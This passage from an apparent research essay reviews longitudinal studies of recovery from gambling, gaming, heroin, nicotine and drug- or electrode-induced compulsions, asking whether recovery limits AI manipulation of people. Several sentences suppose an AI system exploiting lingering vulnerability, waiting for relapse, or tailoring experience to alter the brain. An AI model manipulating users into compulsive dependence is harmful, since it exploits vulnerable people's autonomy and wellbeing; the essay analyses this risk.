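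Afifi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to Slutske's. They point out that most people who had ever been pathological gamblers still had some gambling problems, and that the breakdown is almost the same as for major depression, which doctors regard as chronic. They also object to her figure for unassisted recovery, because many pathological gamblers also have alcohol or mood disorders, and help for those may ease the gambling too. When they counted such help as treatment, unassisted recovery fell from 34% to 18%.

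In *On the Limits of Cross-Sectional Retrospective Data for Characterizing the Course*, Slutske replies that the NESARC data don't show whether people got help for drinking or depression while they had gambling problems or at another time. The true rate of unassisted recovery is therefore probably between 18% and 34%.

Slutske has the better argument about whether the problems are chronic. A person with symptoms in the past year may have relapsed or only recently started, so the 62% with symptoms cannot all count as lasting cases. She also reports that, among people whose disorder dated from before the past year, 62% had only one episode, most often lasting a year or less. But the average number of episodes was 2.8, so the other 38% must have averaged nearly six, and a large minority evidently stopped and started again many times.

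The reply also reports that only 5% of people in the survey with five symptoms, the minimum for a diagnosis, had sought treatment for gambling, compared with 76% of those with all ten. The evidence for recovery from gambling problems without treatment therefore mostly concerns milder cases.

### A birth cohort followed to age 45

Both sides agreed that only a study that follows people forward in time could settle the matter. In *Disordered gambling in a longitudinal birth cohort*, Slutske, Richmond-Rakerd and colleagues (2023) used a long-running study of 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. At age 45, 94% of those still alive took part, so dropout matters much less than in most gambling research.

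Interviewers asked the same people at ages 21, 32 and 45 whether they had had gambling problems in the past year. Of those who had problems, 78.4% had them at only one age, and about 3% had them at all three. Few people with gambling problems seek treatment, so most of these episodes probably ended without it.

The long gaps between interviews may make the problems look briefer than they were. Someone who gambled destructively from 22 to 43 would show up only at age 32 and count as having had a single episode. When the researchers added a shorter question asked at other ages, they identified 180 people who had gambling problems at some point, 72% of them at only one interview. That share is still high, but the gaps were as long as seven years. People who first had problems at 45 also counted as having had a single episode, although they had had no time to relapse.

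Most of the cases were mild as well. Only 2.1% of the cohort met the full criteria for gambling disorder at 32 and 0.7% at 45, so the researchers used a broader definition, which covered 18% of the cohort over the whole period. The results are good evidence that mild gambling problems usually pass, but much weaker evidence about the full disorder.

Vulnerability to gambling problems lasted longer than the episodes did. The researchers measured how well a person's vulnerability at one age predicted their vulnerability at another, on a scale where 0 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. The figure was 0.66 between ages 21 and 32, and 0.70 between 21 and 45. People who had problems at 21 were therefore still at higher risk 24 years later, even if they had stopped in between. An AI system that could reach them again at a bad moment could exploit that remaining vulnerability.

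Much of this evidence predates betting by phone. NESARC dates from the early 2000s, and the Dunedin cohort was already in its thirties when smartphones appeared. *Impact of Gambling on the Internet on Middle-Term and Long-Term Recovery* compared patients with gambling disorder who gambled online with those who gambled offline. Among the 53 patients in the two-year analysis, those who gambled offline had 4.7 times the odds of recovering, with a margin of error from 0.9 to 24. This could mean that moving a product onto a phone makes it much harder to quit, but the result is also compatible with no difference. The study's model of recovery at one year did not include whether patients gambled online or offline.

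### Why estimates for gaming run from 84% to under 1%

Estimates of how often gaming problems persist vary far more. *A Cross-Lagged Study of Developmental Trajectories of Video Game Engagement* (Krossbakken, Pallesen and colleagues, 2018) cites one study in which 84% of people with gaming problems still had them after two years and another in which fewer than 1% did.

The low figure understates persistence because it is a share of all the students followed, most of whom never had the problem. It comes from Carli, Wasserman and Sarchiapone (2016), *A 2-year longitudinal study of prospective predictors of pathological Internet use*, which covered problematic internet use in general rather than gaming alone. Three of the 515 students who stayed in the study, or 0.58%, had the problem throughout. Only 4.3% of students were affected at the start, so the figure could hardly have exceeded 4% even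 if nobody had recovered. Dahl and Bergmark (2020), in *Persistence in Problematic Internet Use*, count only the students who were affected at the start and put persistence at 32%.

The same confusion appears in other papers. In a German survey, 1% of all respondents had gaming problems in every wave. Vadlin and colleagues misreport this as the share of problematic gamers who were still affected a year later. Dahl and Bergmark put persistence among those affected at 35%.

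The 84% figure does use the right group, but it comes from an unusual study. Researchers surveyed about 3,000 children in Singapore, nearly three-quarters of them boys, and counted a child as affected if they had five of ten symptoms. Dahl and Bergmark call this the most generous threshold among the studies they reviewed. The researchers also grouped the children by their answers across all the surveys, which would tend to hide a temporary improvement. Bediou, Cekic and colleagues (2026), who reanalyzed the data in *Problematic gaming in occasional, low, intermediate or heavy use gamers*, report that the surveys ran from 2007 to 2009. The games were therefore also quite different from today's.

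Dahl and Bergmark pooled nine studies of problematic internet use and gaming and found that 50% of people were still affected a year later, with a margin of error from 40% to 61%. The average was 61% in Asian samples and 28% in European and North American ones. This difference may be real, but each Western study had fewer than 20 people whose problems persisted, and the Dutch study's 50% was three people out of six. The lowest figure, 24%, came from Canadian adults with an average age of 46, while most of the other studies covered adolescents.

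Studies that found more cases also tended to find that the problems lasted longer. This would be expected if the studies differed mainly in how strict their thresholds were, because a stricter threshold makes a problem look more temporary even when people's symptoms change in the same way. Suppose that symptom scores follow a bell curve and that people's scores in two surveys have a correlation of 0.55, about what Vadlin and colleagues found among Swedish adolescents over three years. About half of the people who score in the top quarter in the first survey will still be in the top quarter in the second, but only about a fifth of those in the top 2% will still be in the top 2%.

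The Swedish study used the looser of these two definitions. Vadlin and colleagues called adolescents problematic gamers if they scored in the top quarter, which meant at least 11 points out of 52. Of the 360 who scored that high at 13 or 15, 166 (46.1%) still did three years later. Later research on the same adolescents mentions a threshold of 19 points for problematic gaming, so many of the 360 were probably just keen players. The study is therefore not good evidence on whether addiction lasts or ends.

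### Recovery or movement around a cut-off

Geudens and colleagues used a much stricter test. To count as problematic gamers, the Flemish pupils had to exceed three score thresholds and report problems over extended periods or almost daily. Between 1.5% and 1.9% met these criteria in each wave. Of the 344 pupils who answered in all three waves, 14 met them at least once, three of them twice and none all three times.

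These numbers are too small to show that gaming problems pass. Only about six of the 344 pupils met the cut-off in an average wave. If half of those affected had stayed affected each year, we would expect one or two pupils to meet it in all three waves, but there would still be about a one-in-five chance that none did. Geudens and colleagues also warn that pupils with more symptoms may have been more likely to drop out.

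The pupils' scores are more informative than the cut-off. The correlation was 0.52 between the first and second years and 0.60 between the second and third. If each year's changes had lasted, the correlation between the first and third years should have been about 0.31, the product of the two, but it was 0.50. Most of the changes therefore look like temporary movement around each pupil's typical level. Few pupils had serious problems, and the pattern might be different for those who did. Still, it is a good reason not to treat every drop below a cut-off as recovery. *Natural recovery and gaming disorder*, a 2026 case series, raises the same difficulty about addictions in general, because people often move back and forth between problematic and ordinary use.

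Short-term changes in scores probably explain some of the highest remission rates. *Predictors of Spontaneous Remission of Problematic Internet Use in Adolescence* (Wartberg and Lindenberg, 2020) followed 134 German adolescents with problematic internet use who received no treatment. A year later, 96 of them (72%) had dropped below the cut-off. But the researchers had recruited pupils because of their high scores, and people who score unusually high once tend to score lower the next time, even if nothing has changed. Pupils also counted as recovered if their score fell only from 24 to 23 on a scale that runs to 56. Another German study, *Emotional dysregulation predicts problematic gaming in children and youths*, found that 73 of 104 young people with gaming problems (70%) no longer had them after 14 months.

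Krossbakken and colleagues tried to deal with this problem by surveying Norwegians aged 17 to 19 in three successive years and using a statistical model that treats each year's answers as an imperfect sign of an underlying state. They called people addicted if they had all four core symptoms (relapse, withdrawal, conflict and problems caused by gaming) and problem gamers if they had two or three. They estimated that 65% of addicted gamers had recovered from addiction after two years, but this includes 53% who had become problem gamers. Only 12% had moved out of all the heavy-gaming categories. Addicted gamers were much more likely than others to miss both later surveys, so the estimate rests on few cases.

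The table converts the results into constant yearly exit rates and ignores relapse. It includes *Longitudinal associations between perceived benefits and costs of internet gaming* (Yang, Wang and Ramos, 2026), a Chinese study in which about 40% of high-school pupils with gaming disorder still had it a year later. The Singapore figure and the persistence rate for Carli and colleagues' students come from Dahl and Bergmark.

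| Source | Sample | Follow-up | Still affected | Yearly exit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartberg and Lindenberg | German adolescents with high scores | 1 year | 28% | 72% |
| Yang and colleagues | Chinese pupils | 1 year | 40% | 60% |
| *Emotional dysregulation predicts problematic gaming in children and youths* | German children and youths | 14 months | 30% | 65% |
| Carli and colleagues | German students | 2 years | 32% | 43% |
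| Krossbakken and colleagues | Norwegian adolescents | 2 years | 35% | 41% |
| Dahl and Bergmark | Singapore children | 2 years | 84% | 8% |
| Vadlin and colleagues | Swedish adolescents | 3 years | 46% | 23% |

The rates in the last column are 60% or more for studies that lasted about a year and 8% to 43% for longer ones. If people recovered at a steady rate, the length of the follow-up should make little difference. Movement around a cut-off would produce this pattern, because many people close to the cut-off would cross it in the first year and few others would cross it later. The studies also differ in age, country and definition, so the pattern is only a hint that the longer studies are a better guide. Their rates are not clearly higher than the 16% a year for cocaine dependence. Many gaming problems end without treatment, but the evidence does not show that people recover from gaming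 problems more easily than from drug addiction.

### New cases and steady prevalence

Among the Chinese pupils, new cases almost offset the recoveries. Yang and colleagues found gaming disorder in 14.8% of pupils at the start and 13.9% a year later, although about 60% of those first affected had recovered. They report new cases in 5.4% of all pupils, but this does not fit their other figures. Since 5.7% were affected both times, new cases would have to be about 8% to bring the total to 13.9%.

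The same turnover appears in other studies. Among the Swedish adolescents, 194 left the top quarter of scores and 129 others entered it. In the Dunedin cohort, 29% of people with gambling problems at age 45 had not had them at any earlier interview. So even when the number of problem users is steady, they may not be the same people.

However, people who move back and forth across a cut-off count as new cases each time they return. In the Norwegian model, nobody moved from the group without heavy or problematic gaming into the other groups between the ages of 17 and 19. The researchers infer that gaming problems begin earlier. If so, some of the new cases in studies of older adolescents are probably people who already had symptoms. The 29% in Dunedin is harder to explain this way, because researchers there had asked about gambling problems at five earlier ages. They could still have missed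 episodes between interviews.

Some people who stop gaming might take up gambling instead. Vadlin and colleagues cite a study of adults who played free social games and had never gambled online, about 26% of whom had started gambling online six months later. But only 26 of the Swedish adolescents in their own study had gambling problems at the second survey. Even if all 26 were among the 194 who were no longer in the top quarter for gaming, switching to gambling would account for less than a seventh of the improvement.

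The Swedish study has now run long enough to separate lasting problems from temporary ones more convincingly. *Gaming disorder symptoms and psychiatric comorbidity from adolescence to early adulthood* (Savander, Olofsdotter and colleagues, 2026) used four surveys, from an average age of 14 to an average age of 23, to group 1,721 people by how their symptoms changed. Most (83.4%) had few symptoms, which declined further as they grew up. Another 12.3% had moderate symptoms that stayed about the same. The remaining 4.3% (74 people) had the highest scores at the start, just below the threshold for problematic gaming, and their scores had risen sharply by the last survey.

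Random movement around a cut-off is unlikely to produce a rise like that over nearly ten years. The size of the group is less certain, because the statistical method divides people into groups even when they differ only by degree. A version with five groups also fitted the data somewhat better. People who answered only one survey had more symptoms on average than those in the analysis, so the share who got worse may be higher than 4.3%.

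## In which cases does compulsion persist?

Few of the gamblers and gamers researchers have followed clearly had a serious problem for decades. The best evidence of compulsion lasting that long comes from heroin, nicotine, a class of drugs for Parkinson's disease, and electrodes, all of which act on the brain more directly than a screen can. Each is a possible counterexample to the premise that human behavior resists capture. How much each one counts depends on how many people it affects, how long the compulsion lasts, and whether it ends once the cause is gone.

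### Heroin

Household surveys miss so many heroin users that better evidence comes from cohorts, groups of users whom researchers follow for years. These cohorts start with people who are already dependent, so they can't show what share of people who try heroin become dependent. Marel, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health*, estimate that a study starting before first use would need about 90,000 participants.

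Researchers recruited 615 heroin users in Sydney in 2001 and 2002, most of whom were just entering treatment. The participants were 29 on average and had used heroin for almost ten years. The researchers interviewed 401 of them again 18 to 20 years later. The share who had been dependent in the past month had fallen from 97.6% to 14.5%, although 24.4% still used heroin.

By then, however, 109 of the original 615 participants (17.7%) had died, and the researchers did not interview another 105. About 56% of the original group were therefore known to be alive and no longer dependent. Every participant had received treatment at some point, typically six times for a total of six and a half years, and just under half were in treatment at the last interview. The study is therefore not evidence of remission without treatment. Some of those counted as no longer dependent were taking methadone or buprenorphine,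 opioids that doctors prescribe to prevent withdrawal. The one-month test is also generous, because a person between two relapses would pass it.

Nearly all the improvement came in the first 11 years, when the share of participants who were dependent fell from 97.6% to about 15%. That is equivalent to about 16% of those still dependent recovering each year, the same rate as for cocaine in the American survey data. At that rate, only about 4% would still have been dependent eight years later, but the share stayed level. Either relapses were offsetting recoveries, or the people who remained dependent were much less likely to recover. An earlier analysis of the same cohort supports the second explanation, at least in part. It found that about a fifth of participants were likely to be using heroin throughout the first 11 years, while one in six quit within three years and stayed off it.

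*A 33-Year Follow-up of Narcotics Addicts* (Hser, Hoffman and colleagues, 2001) describes a much worse outcome. It traced 581 men whom California had sent to a compulsory treatment program for offenders between 1962 and 1964. By 1996–97, 284 of them (48.9%) were dead. The researchers interviewed 242 survivors, whose average age was 57. Of these, 55.8% tested negative for heroin, 20.7% tested positive, 9.5% refused the test and 14.0% were incarcerated and not tested. Two in five had used heroin in the past year. On average, 30 years had passed between a man's first use of heroin and his last. Only 113 men had been off heroin for at least five years, 46.7% of those interviewed and 19% of the original group.

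*33-Year Study Finds Lifelong, Lethal Consequences of Heroin Addiction* (Zickler, 2001), a US government summary of the study, puts the men's death rate at 50 to 100 times that of other men their age. That cannot be right, because 49% of the men died over 33 years, or about 2% a year. A fiftieth of that is 0.04%, which is too low even for healthy young adults.

The California study also shows that a short period of abstinence predicts little about later abstinence. Hser and colleagues grouped the men by how long they had been off heroin when interviewed in 1985 or 1986, then checked who was abstinent about a decade later.

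| Status in 1985–86 | Men | Abstinent in 1996–97 |
|---|---|---|
| Using heroin | 85 | 15.3% |
| Abstinent for up to 5 years | 66 | 16.7% |
| Abstinent for 6 to 15 years | 36 | 75.0% |
| Abstinent for more than 15 years | 34 | 72.2% |

Men who had been off heroin for a few years did hardly better than men who were still using it. A survey that asked only about the past year would have counted many of the men who had stopped as recovered. The often-repeated finding that a quarter relapse even after 15 years of abstinence rests on nine or ten men. Relapse that late appears to be rarer with alcohol. Hser and colleagues contrast their result with a study of alcohol abusers who seldom relapsed after five years.

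Other long-term studies report results between these two or below them. Heilig and colleagues report that under 30% of people with opioid addiction who are still alive after 10 to 30 years are stably abstinent. *The data for the maturing out hypothesis*, a United Nations article on older cohorts, cites one study in which 19% of 108 former patients in Puerto Rico had been continuously abstinent for at least three years, and another in which 40% of 100 patients met the same standard 20 years after hospital treatment. Chestnut Health Systems' *The Trajectories of Opioid Addiction* (2015), which summarizes a review of 28 long-term studies, says results vary partly because studies define abstinence differently.

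The low abstinence figures are compatible with the Australian result, since a person who takes methadone, or uses heroin twice a month, may be neither dependent nor abstinent. The Australians also had universal healthcare and subsidized methadone, while the Californians were offenders whom the courts had forced into a program in the early 1960s. In judging capture, dependence is the better measure of how long the drug controls someone, though abstinence better indicates how easily it could regain control.

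Most heroin users stop many times. Xia, Seaman and colleagues (2015), in *Factors affecting repeated cessations of injecting drug use and relapses*, studied 405 surviving drug injectors from a medical practice in Edinburgh. Only 18 (4%) had never gone three months without injecting, and half had stopped for at least that long within a year and a half of starting. But 37% of those who stopped were injecting again within a year, and 59% within five years. One person had switched between injecting and not injecting 81 times. After two years without injecting, the risk of relapse was a tenth of what it had been in the first two months. These figures probably make the whole group's recovery look better than it was, because 223 other members had died before the interviews and because people can stop injecting without giving up heroin.

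When heroin addiction persists, it is usually because people return to the drug after quitting. Heroin is therefore an unreliable way to control someone every day for 20 years, but the periods without it would matter much less to a manipulator who could wait for the next relapse.

Compulsion can persist after the drug has left a person's body. *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder* (McCarty, Priest and Korthuis, 2017) describes two federal hospitals in Kentucky and Texas that took patients through withdrawal from the 1930s onward and gave them work and a healthy rural life. The patients had no supervision once they left, and many returned to drugs. In the Sydney cohort, people who had been through detoxification since their last interview had about twice the odds of being dependent, although this may be because people in the worst trouble sought it most often. *Risk and protective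 factors for relapse after residential substance use treatment* (Naeem, Rasheed and Ali, 2026) cites evidence that over 60% of patients relapse within a year of treatment. Abstinence after 6 to 12 months looked lower in the heroin studies it reviewed than in the alcohol studies, but no study compared the two directly.

The soldiers who came home from Vietnam were an exception, but they had left behind the setting in which they took heroin. Patients who leave a hospital usually go back to the place where they used the drug. If dependence on an AI system worked the same way, switching the system off for a month might achieve little for a user who then returned to the same phone and the same lonely evenings.

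Not all of this heroin use is compulsion in the strict sense, which requires that the person wants to stop. Heilig and colleagues contrast addiction with obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which a person may wash their hands until the skin is injured while consciously wanting to stop. People with addictions don't always want to stop, and most can still make good choices much of the time. On this account, addiction makes bad choices more likely but not inevitable. How much more likely depends partly on the state of the body. In an experiment published in 1940, chimpanzees normally chose a banana over morphine, but chose morphine when they were dependent on it and in withdrawal.

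### Nicotine

Most attempts to quit smoking fail. In *Shape of the relapse curve and long-term abstinence among untreated smokers* (2004), John Hughes, Josue Keely and Shelly Naud reviewed studies of smokers who tried to quit without treatment. Most relapsed within about a week, and only 3% to 5% of attempts led to lasting abstinence, measured six to twelve months later. Yet the American survey data suggest that about 84% of people who become dependent on nicotine eventually remit.

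Both figures can be right if smokers keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 4% chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. A smoker would then need 17 attempts to have an even chance of quitting. Smokers who tried once every two years would quit at a rate of about 2% a year, which is consistent with the survey's half-life of about 30 years. A product can therefore lose most of its users even if almost every attempt to quit fails, but only over a lifetime.

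Of the men in California who had been off heroin for at least five years, 51.3% still used tobacco. Nicotine controls much less of a person's behavior than heroin does, since a smoker can keep a job, raise children and vote as before. Nicotine would therefore be a better model than heroin for a manipulator who wanted only a small, regular action from a great many people.

### Drugs for Parkinson's disease

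People with Parkinson's disease gradually lose dopamine, a brain chemical that helps control movement and plays a part in learning from rewards. Doctors can prescribe levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or dopamine agonists, which activate the brain's dopamine receptors directly. Some patients who take agonists begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively. Neurologists call these problems impulse control disorders.

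The most informative study followed 411 French patients who had been ill for no more than five years. Specialists interviewed them once a year for up to five years. *Data from: Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders* (Corvol, 2019) reports that 306 of them had no impulse control disorder at the start. The estimated risk of developing one within five years was 51.5% among those who had ever taken an agonist and 12.4% among those who had not. Accounts of the study often cite 46%, which is the risk for both groups together. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* (Witt, Levin and colleagues, 2024), a German clinical guideline, mistakenly gives it as the risk for users.

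These numbers are high partly because of who took part and what counted as a disorder. The patients were fairly young, with an average age of 62, according to the American Academy of Neurology's press release about the study, *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018). Younger patients are more likely to receive agonists and to develop these disorders. Compulsive gambling was the least common problem, affecting 4% of patients at the start of the study, compared with 11% for compulsive or binge eating. Witt and colleagues add that patients don't always find the behavior distressing and may even enjoy it, so some cases are not compulsion in the strict sense. In the largest survey they cite, of more than 3,000 patients, 14% had a disorder.

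Even with smaller numbers, the evidence that the drugs cause the behavior would be strong. In the French study, patients who took more of an agonist, or took it for longer, were more likely to have a disorder. Levodopa, which treats the same disease, had no comparable association. The disorders also tended to fade when patients stopped taking agonists. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2017), an earlier report on the study, found that the disorders remained common among patients who had cut their daily dose by more than half. Only patients who had stopped altogether showed no statistically significant difference from people who had never taken agonists.

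Parkinson's disease could be part of the cause, since it damages the same dopamine system, but agonists seem to have similar effects in people without it. Doctors also prescribe them for prolactinoma, a usually benign tumor of the pituitary gland. *Treatment of Prolactinoma*, a medical review, reports impulse control disorders in 8% to 25% of these patients. On a questionnaire about hypersexuality, 8% of the treated patients were positive, compared with none of the comparison group. But the dose did not predict who had problems, which fits poorly with the French results.

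The main weakness in the case for causation is that doctors chose who took the drugs instead of assigning them at random. The difference in age could explain some of the gap between users and non-users, but not why the disorders fade after people stop taking the drugs.

Agonists probably have the strongest effect on people who were already vulnerable, and the evidence doesn't show that they create compulsion in people with no tendency toward it. The French researchers selected patients who were free of the disorders when the study began, but some may have had one earlier. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* compared 613 Spanish patients with 179 people who did not have Parkinson's. Impulse control disorders affected 12.7% of the patients and 1.6% of the others, but the affected patients were more likely than other patients to have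 had such problems before. A personal or family history of alcohol or gambling addiction also raises the risk, according to Witt and colleagues. Still, many of these patients had lived among shops, food and places to gamble for six decades before their brain chemistry changed and compulsion followed.

Most patients recover gradually after they stop taking the drug. Thirty French patients with a disorder stopped taking agonists during the study, and half were free of it after a year. Witt and colleagues report that about 30% still had one after two years. The disorders therefore had a half-life of roughly one year, compared with four for cocaine dependence. The sample is small, and no comparable group kept taking the drug, so some patients might have improved without stopping.

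*Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* is more pessimistic. Of its 78 patients, 53.8% still had a disorder after an average of 4.4 years, and the paper suggests that neurologists should regard these disorders as chronic. But doctors decided to withdraw the agonist in only 19.2% of the patients, and to cut the dose by more than half in another 12.8% at most. Most patients were still taking much of the drug that had probably caused the problem, so the result provides little evidence about whether the compulsion would persist without it.

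Some patients can't stop taking agonists, because withdrawal can cause a syndrome of its own. *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes*, another part of the German guideline, discusses this syndrome. In one group of patients who had it, 61% recovered within six months, 23% took more than a year, and 15% were unable to give up the drug.

These disorders weaken the argument from recovery in a way that heroin does not, because the patients developed compulsions for ordinary activities that most people manage without difficulty, rather than for the drug itself. The ability to walk past a slot machine therefore depends on the state of the brain, which a pill can change. But a manipulator who supplied the pill couldn't choose which compulsion it produced. One patient may gamble and another may binge on food. The evidence also doesn't show that words or images could alter the dopamine system as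 strongly as a daily dose of an agonist does.

### Electrodes

An electrode bypasses the senses and the bloodstream. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described the woman with the stimulator and the dial, who is the clearest known case of human compulsion from direct stimulation. She meets the strict definition better than many heroin users, because she tried to limit her use of the device and failed. Her breaks from it were too short to show whether the compulsion would have faded if she had lost the device for good.

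Someone who presses a button all day may not crave the pleasure. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), the psychiatrist Robert Heath described two men who carried stimulators with buttons connected to different parts of their brains. One, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that gave him little pleasure. It made him feel that he was about to recall a memory, and he kept pressing to try to recall it clearly. The other had narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden sleep, and used his stimulator to stay awake, although he also found it pleasant.

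Heath's report suggests that self-stimulation is ordinary behavior with various motives rather than the pursuit of an irresistible pleasure. That is reassuring about electrodes but less so about products that people use repeatedly. If a man could keep pressing a button because he had almost recalled a memory, a designer may not need to give people much pleasure to keep them coming back.

Three patients can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Doctors are more likely to publish a strange case than an uneventful one, and nobody knows how many people with the same implant would have behaved like Portenoy's patient. Her pain also gave her an unusually strong reason to start using the device. Heath's patients were seriously ill too, and he had no comparison group.

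The position of the electrode matters a great deal. Witt and colleagues recommend electrically stimulating the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, to treat impulse control disorders in suitable patients with Parkinson's disease. Stimulation there may therefore help to relieve compulsion, even though stimulation elsewhere in the brain produced it. A well-placed electrode might keep almost anyone in a state of compulsion, but no experiment has tested this, and none could do so ethically.

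### Compulsion through sight and sound alone

Among the California men, an average of 30 years passed between first and last use of heroin. Some people in the American surveys also remained dependent on alcohol or nicotine for decades. These cases refute the claim that no stimulus can hold a person that long. Anyone who argues that recovery shows a limit to AI manipulation has to allow that a strong enough influence would hold some people for most of their adult lives.

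A stimulus that causes lasting compulsion in everyone is harder to find. About half of the French patients who took dopamine agonists developed no disorder within five years, although the drug acted on their dopamine receptors every day. Nearly all of the surviving injectors in Edinburgh had stopped for at least three months. Electrodes are the only possible exception, but there is too little evidence to show that they are one.

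Stimuli that work only through sight and sound have an even weaker record of sustaining compulsion. Gambling is the best documented, and in the Dunedin cohort very few people with gambling problems had them at every main interview. No known game, machine or message has held most of the people exposed to it for decades against their will. The counterexamples do not weaken this part of the argument from recovery, leaving aside whether an AI system might itself use drugs or brain devices.

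However, this only describes what people have built so far, and the Parkinson's patients are a reason not to treat it as a law of human nature. The slot machines and shops around them had not changed, but a moderate change in brain chemistry was enough to make some of them lose control. Experience also changes the brain, as it does when a habit forms. We don't know whether experience that an AI has tailored to one person could change the brain enough to have the same effect.

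## Why do people stop?

Recovery from addiction to drugs or games shows a limit to AI manipulation only if whatever makes people stop would also work against an AI system. Researchers disagree about what makes people stop. Some treat addiction as a kind of choice, some as a brain disease, and some as a deeply learned habit. All of them accept that many people recover, so remission rates alone can't show which view is right.

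### Addiction as a series of short-sighted choices

Heyman thinks people with addictions choose the drug because it is the best option at that moment. Drugs bring benefits at once and harms later, including making everything else in life worse. Someone who compares only tonight's options will take the drug, even though they would not if they compared whole months. Psychologists call this habit of comparing only current values melioration. Satel and Lilienfeld (2014), in *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy*, report Heyman's point that a person can become addicted by deciding each day to use a drug, without ever deciding to become an addict.

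An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a person spends each evening either on a drug or on something else, such as family. If the person spent *n* of the last ten evenings on the drug, a drug evening is worth 12 − *n* points and any other evening is worth 9 − *n*.

| Drug evenings in the last ten | Value of the drug tonight | Value of something else tonight |
|---|---|---|
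| 0 | 12 | 9 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | −1 |

On any given evening, using the drug gives 3 more points than not using it. But each use also takes a point off each of the next ten evenings, for a net loss of 7. A person who never uses the drug gets 90 points every ten evenings, and a person who always uses it gets 20.

A person who quits after long use is worse off at first, getting −1 points on the first evening instead of the 2 they would get by using the drug. By the fourth evening they do as well as they did just before quitting, and by the end of the seventh they have made up the loss. After ten evenings without the drug, they are back to 9 points an evening, but the drug would still give them 12, so the temptation lasts longer than the discomfort of quitting.

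Heyman expects people to quit for two kinds of reason. First, the alternative may improve by more than 3 points, or a higher price or the risk of arrest may make the drug worse by that much, which removes the drug's advantage. Second, the person may start comparing longer periods, over which the alternative is already better.

He also cites laboratory evidence that choices can go wrong in this way. In an experiment he ran with Richard Herrnstein, subjects got the lowest possible total reward if they divided their choices in proportion to the rewards each option had given, yet they drifted toward that pattern. In another experiment, current and former heavy drug users were more likely than other people to make the short-sighted choice. This second result complicates the claim that addiction is ordinary choice, because either drug use has a lasting effect on how people choose, or people who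 choose this way are more likely to become addicted.

### Family, money and the law

Heyman's main evidence from outside the laboratory is the factors that predict quitting. Single people stay addicted longer. People with more schooling, higher incomes and no other psychiatric or medical problems are more likely to stop. Former users give reasons for quitting such as money, fear of the courts, the trouble of living illegally, and wanting their children or parents to respect them. Heyman argues that these considerations shape any major decision but do not cure Alzheimer's disease or diabetes.

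The list is less decisive than he suggests. Marriage may help people quit, but quitting may also make it easier to marry or stay married. People also explain their past decisions more neatly than they made them. The contrast between addiction and other diseases is weaker for diabetes than for Alzheimer's. Heilig and colleagues cite an influential comparison from 2000, which found that personal choices and surroundings matter in diabetes, high blood pressure and asthma much as they do in addiction. Better evidence comes from people whose circumstances changed for reasons unrelated to their wish to quit.

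### Soldiers who came home from Vietnam

The most famous of these cases is that of the American soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam. *Lee Robins’ studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) traces the research on them to 1971, when two congressmen claimed that 10% to 15% of servicemen there were addicted. The army began to test soldiers' urine before they flew home, and those who tested positive had to go through detoxification, which delayed their return by two weeks. According to Satel and Lilienfeld, most soldiers stopped using opiates when they heard about the test, and almost all of those held back passed on their second attempt.

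The sociologist Lee Robins then drew a random sample of 450 enlisted men who had returned in September 1971 and a second sample of 450 who had tested positive that month. Her team interviewed 95% of the men 8 to 12 months after their return and collected urine samples from 92%. In the random sample, 34% had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20% had used opiates heavily enough to have withdrawal symptoms for at least two days. After coming home, 10% used heroin at least once, but just under 1% became addicted again. That is about one in twenty of those who had been addicted, which matches the 95% remission rate given in other accounts of the study.

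The three-year results are less clear. Hall and Weier report that 5% of the veterans had been addicted at some point during those three years. If all of those men had also been addicted in Vietnam, about a quarter of the men addicted there relapsed, twice the 12% that Satel and Lilienfeld give.

Most of the veterans said heroin was easy to get where they lived. Their main reasons for not using it were fear of addiction, illness and arrest, and the strong disapproval of friends and family. The heroin at home was also worse than in Vietnam. In Vietnam, heroin of about 90% purity cost around $6 a day. Most users smoked it, and only 9% had injected it. At home, a $20 bag was about 10% pure, so weak that injecting was the most efficient way to use it.

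Relief at leaving the war cannot be the whole explanation, because the veterans' use of other drugs did not also fall. They used cannabis, which was widely available at home and more acceptable than heroin, at similar rates after they returned. Heavy drinking had fallen from about one man in four before the war to one in six in Vietnam, where the army allowed enlisted men only beer. It rose again after they returned, and three years later more than a third of the veterans had a major problem with alcohol. These problems were especially common among those who had used heroin. The use of each drug broadly followed its price, availability and reputation, as the choice account predicts. The recovery rate for heroin also overstates how many of the men were free of dependence, since some had returned to heavy drinking.

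The study is weaker evidence about long addictions, because most of the soldiers had used heroin for under a year. The few who became addicted again and sought treatment relapsed at the same rate as patients at the federal hospital in Kentucky.

### Paying people to abstain

Some treatment programs deliberately change people's incentives by paying them for drug-free urine or breath tests, a method called contingency management. *Decisional incentive sensitivity is linked to contingency management outcome*, a preliminary study of people with cocaine use disorder, gives a typical schedule. The first clean sample earned a $2.50 voucher, each later voucher was worth $1.25 more than the one before, and every three clean samples in a row earned a $10 bonus. The 36th and last sample, after 12 weeks, was worth $46.25, and a participant whose samples were all clean earned $997.50 in total. Participants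 also had therapy twice a week.

These payments are small compared with the harm addiction does, yet they change behavior. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder*, a meta-analysis, found that 18 of 22 studies reported a significant effect on abstinence from stimulants such as cocaine. The average effect was large enough that about 76% of paid patients did better than the average patient in the comparison groups, and the figure for illicit opioids was 72%. People in treatment tend to be the harder cases, so their response to a few dollars is strong evidence against the idea that they cannot do otherwise.

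*Financial incentives for smoking cessation in low-income smokers* describes a trial in which payments of up to $750 raised the share of people who had quit after 12 months from 5.0% to 14.7%. Even so, about 85% of those offered the money still smoked. Larger payments tend to work better, and a review of programs that mostly paid less (a median of $120) found no lasting effect.

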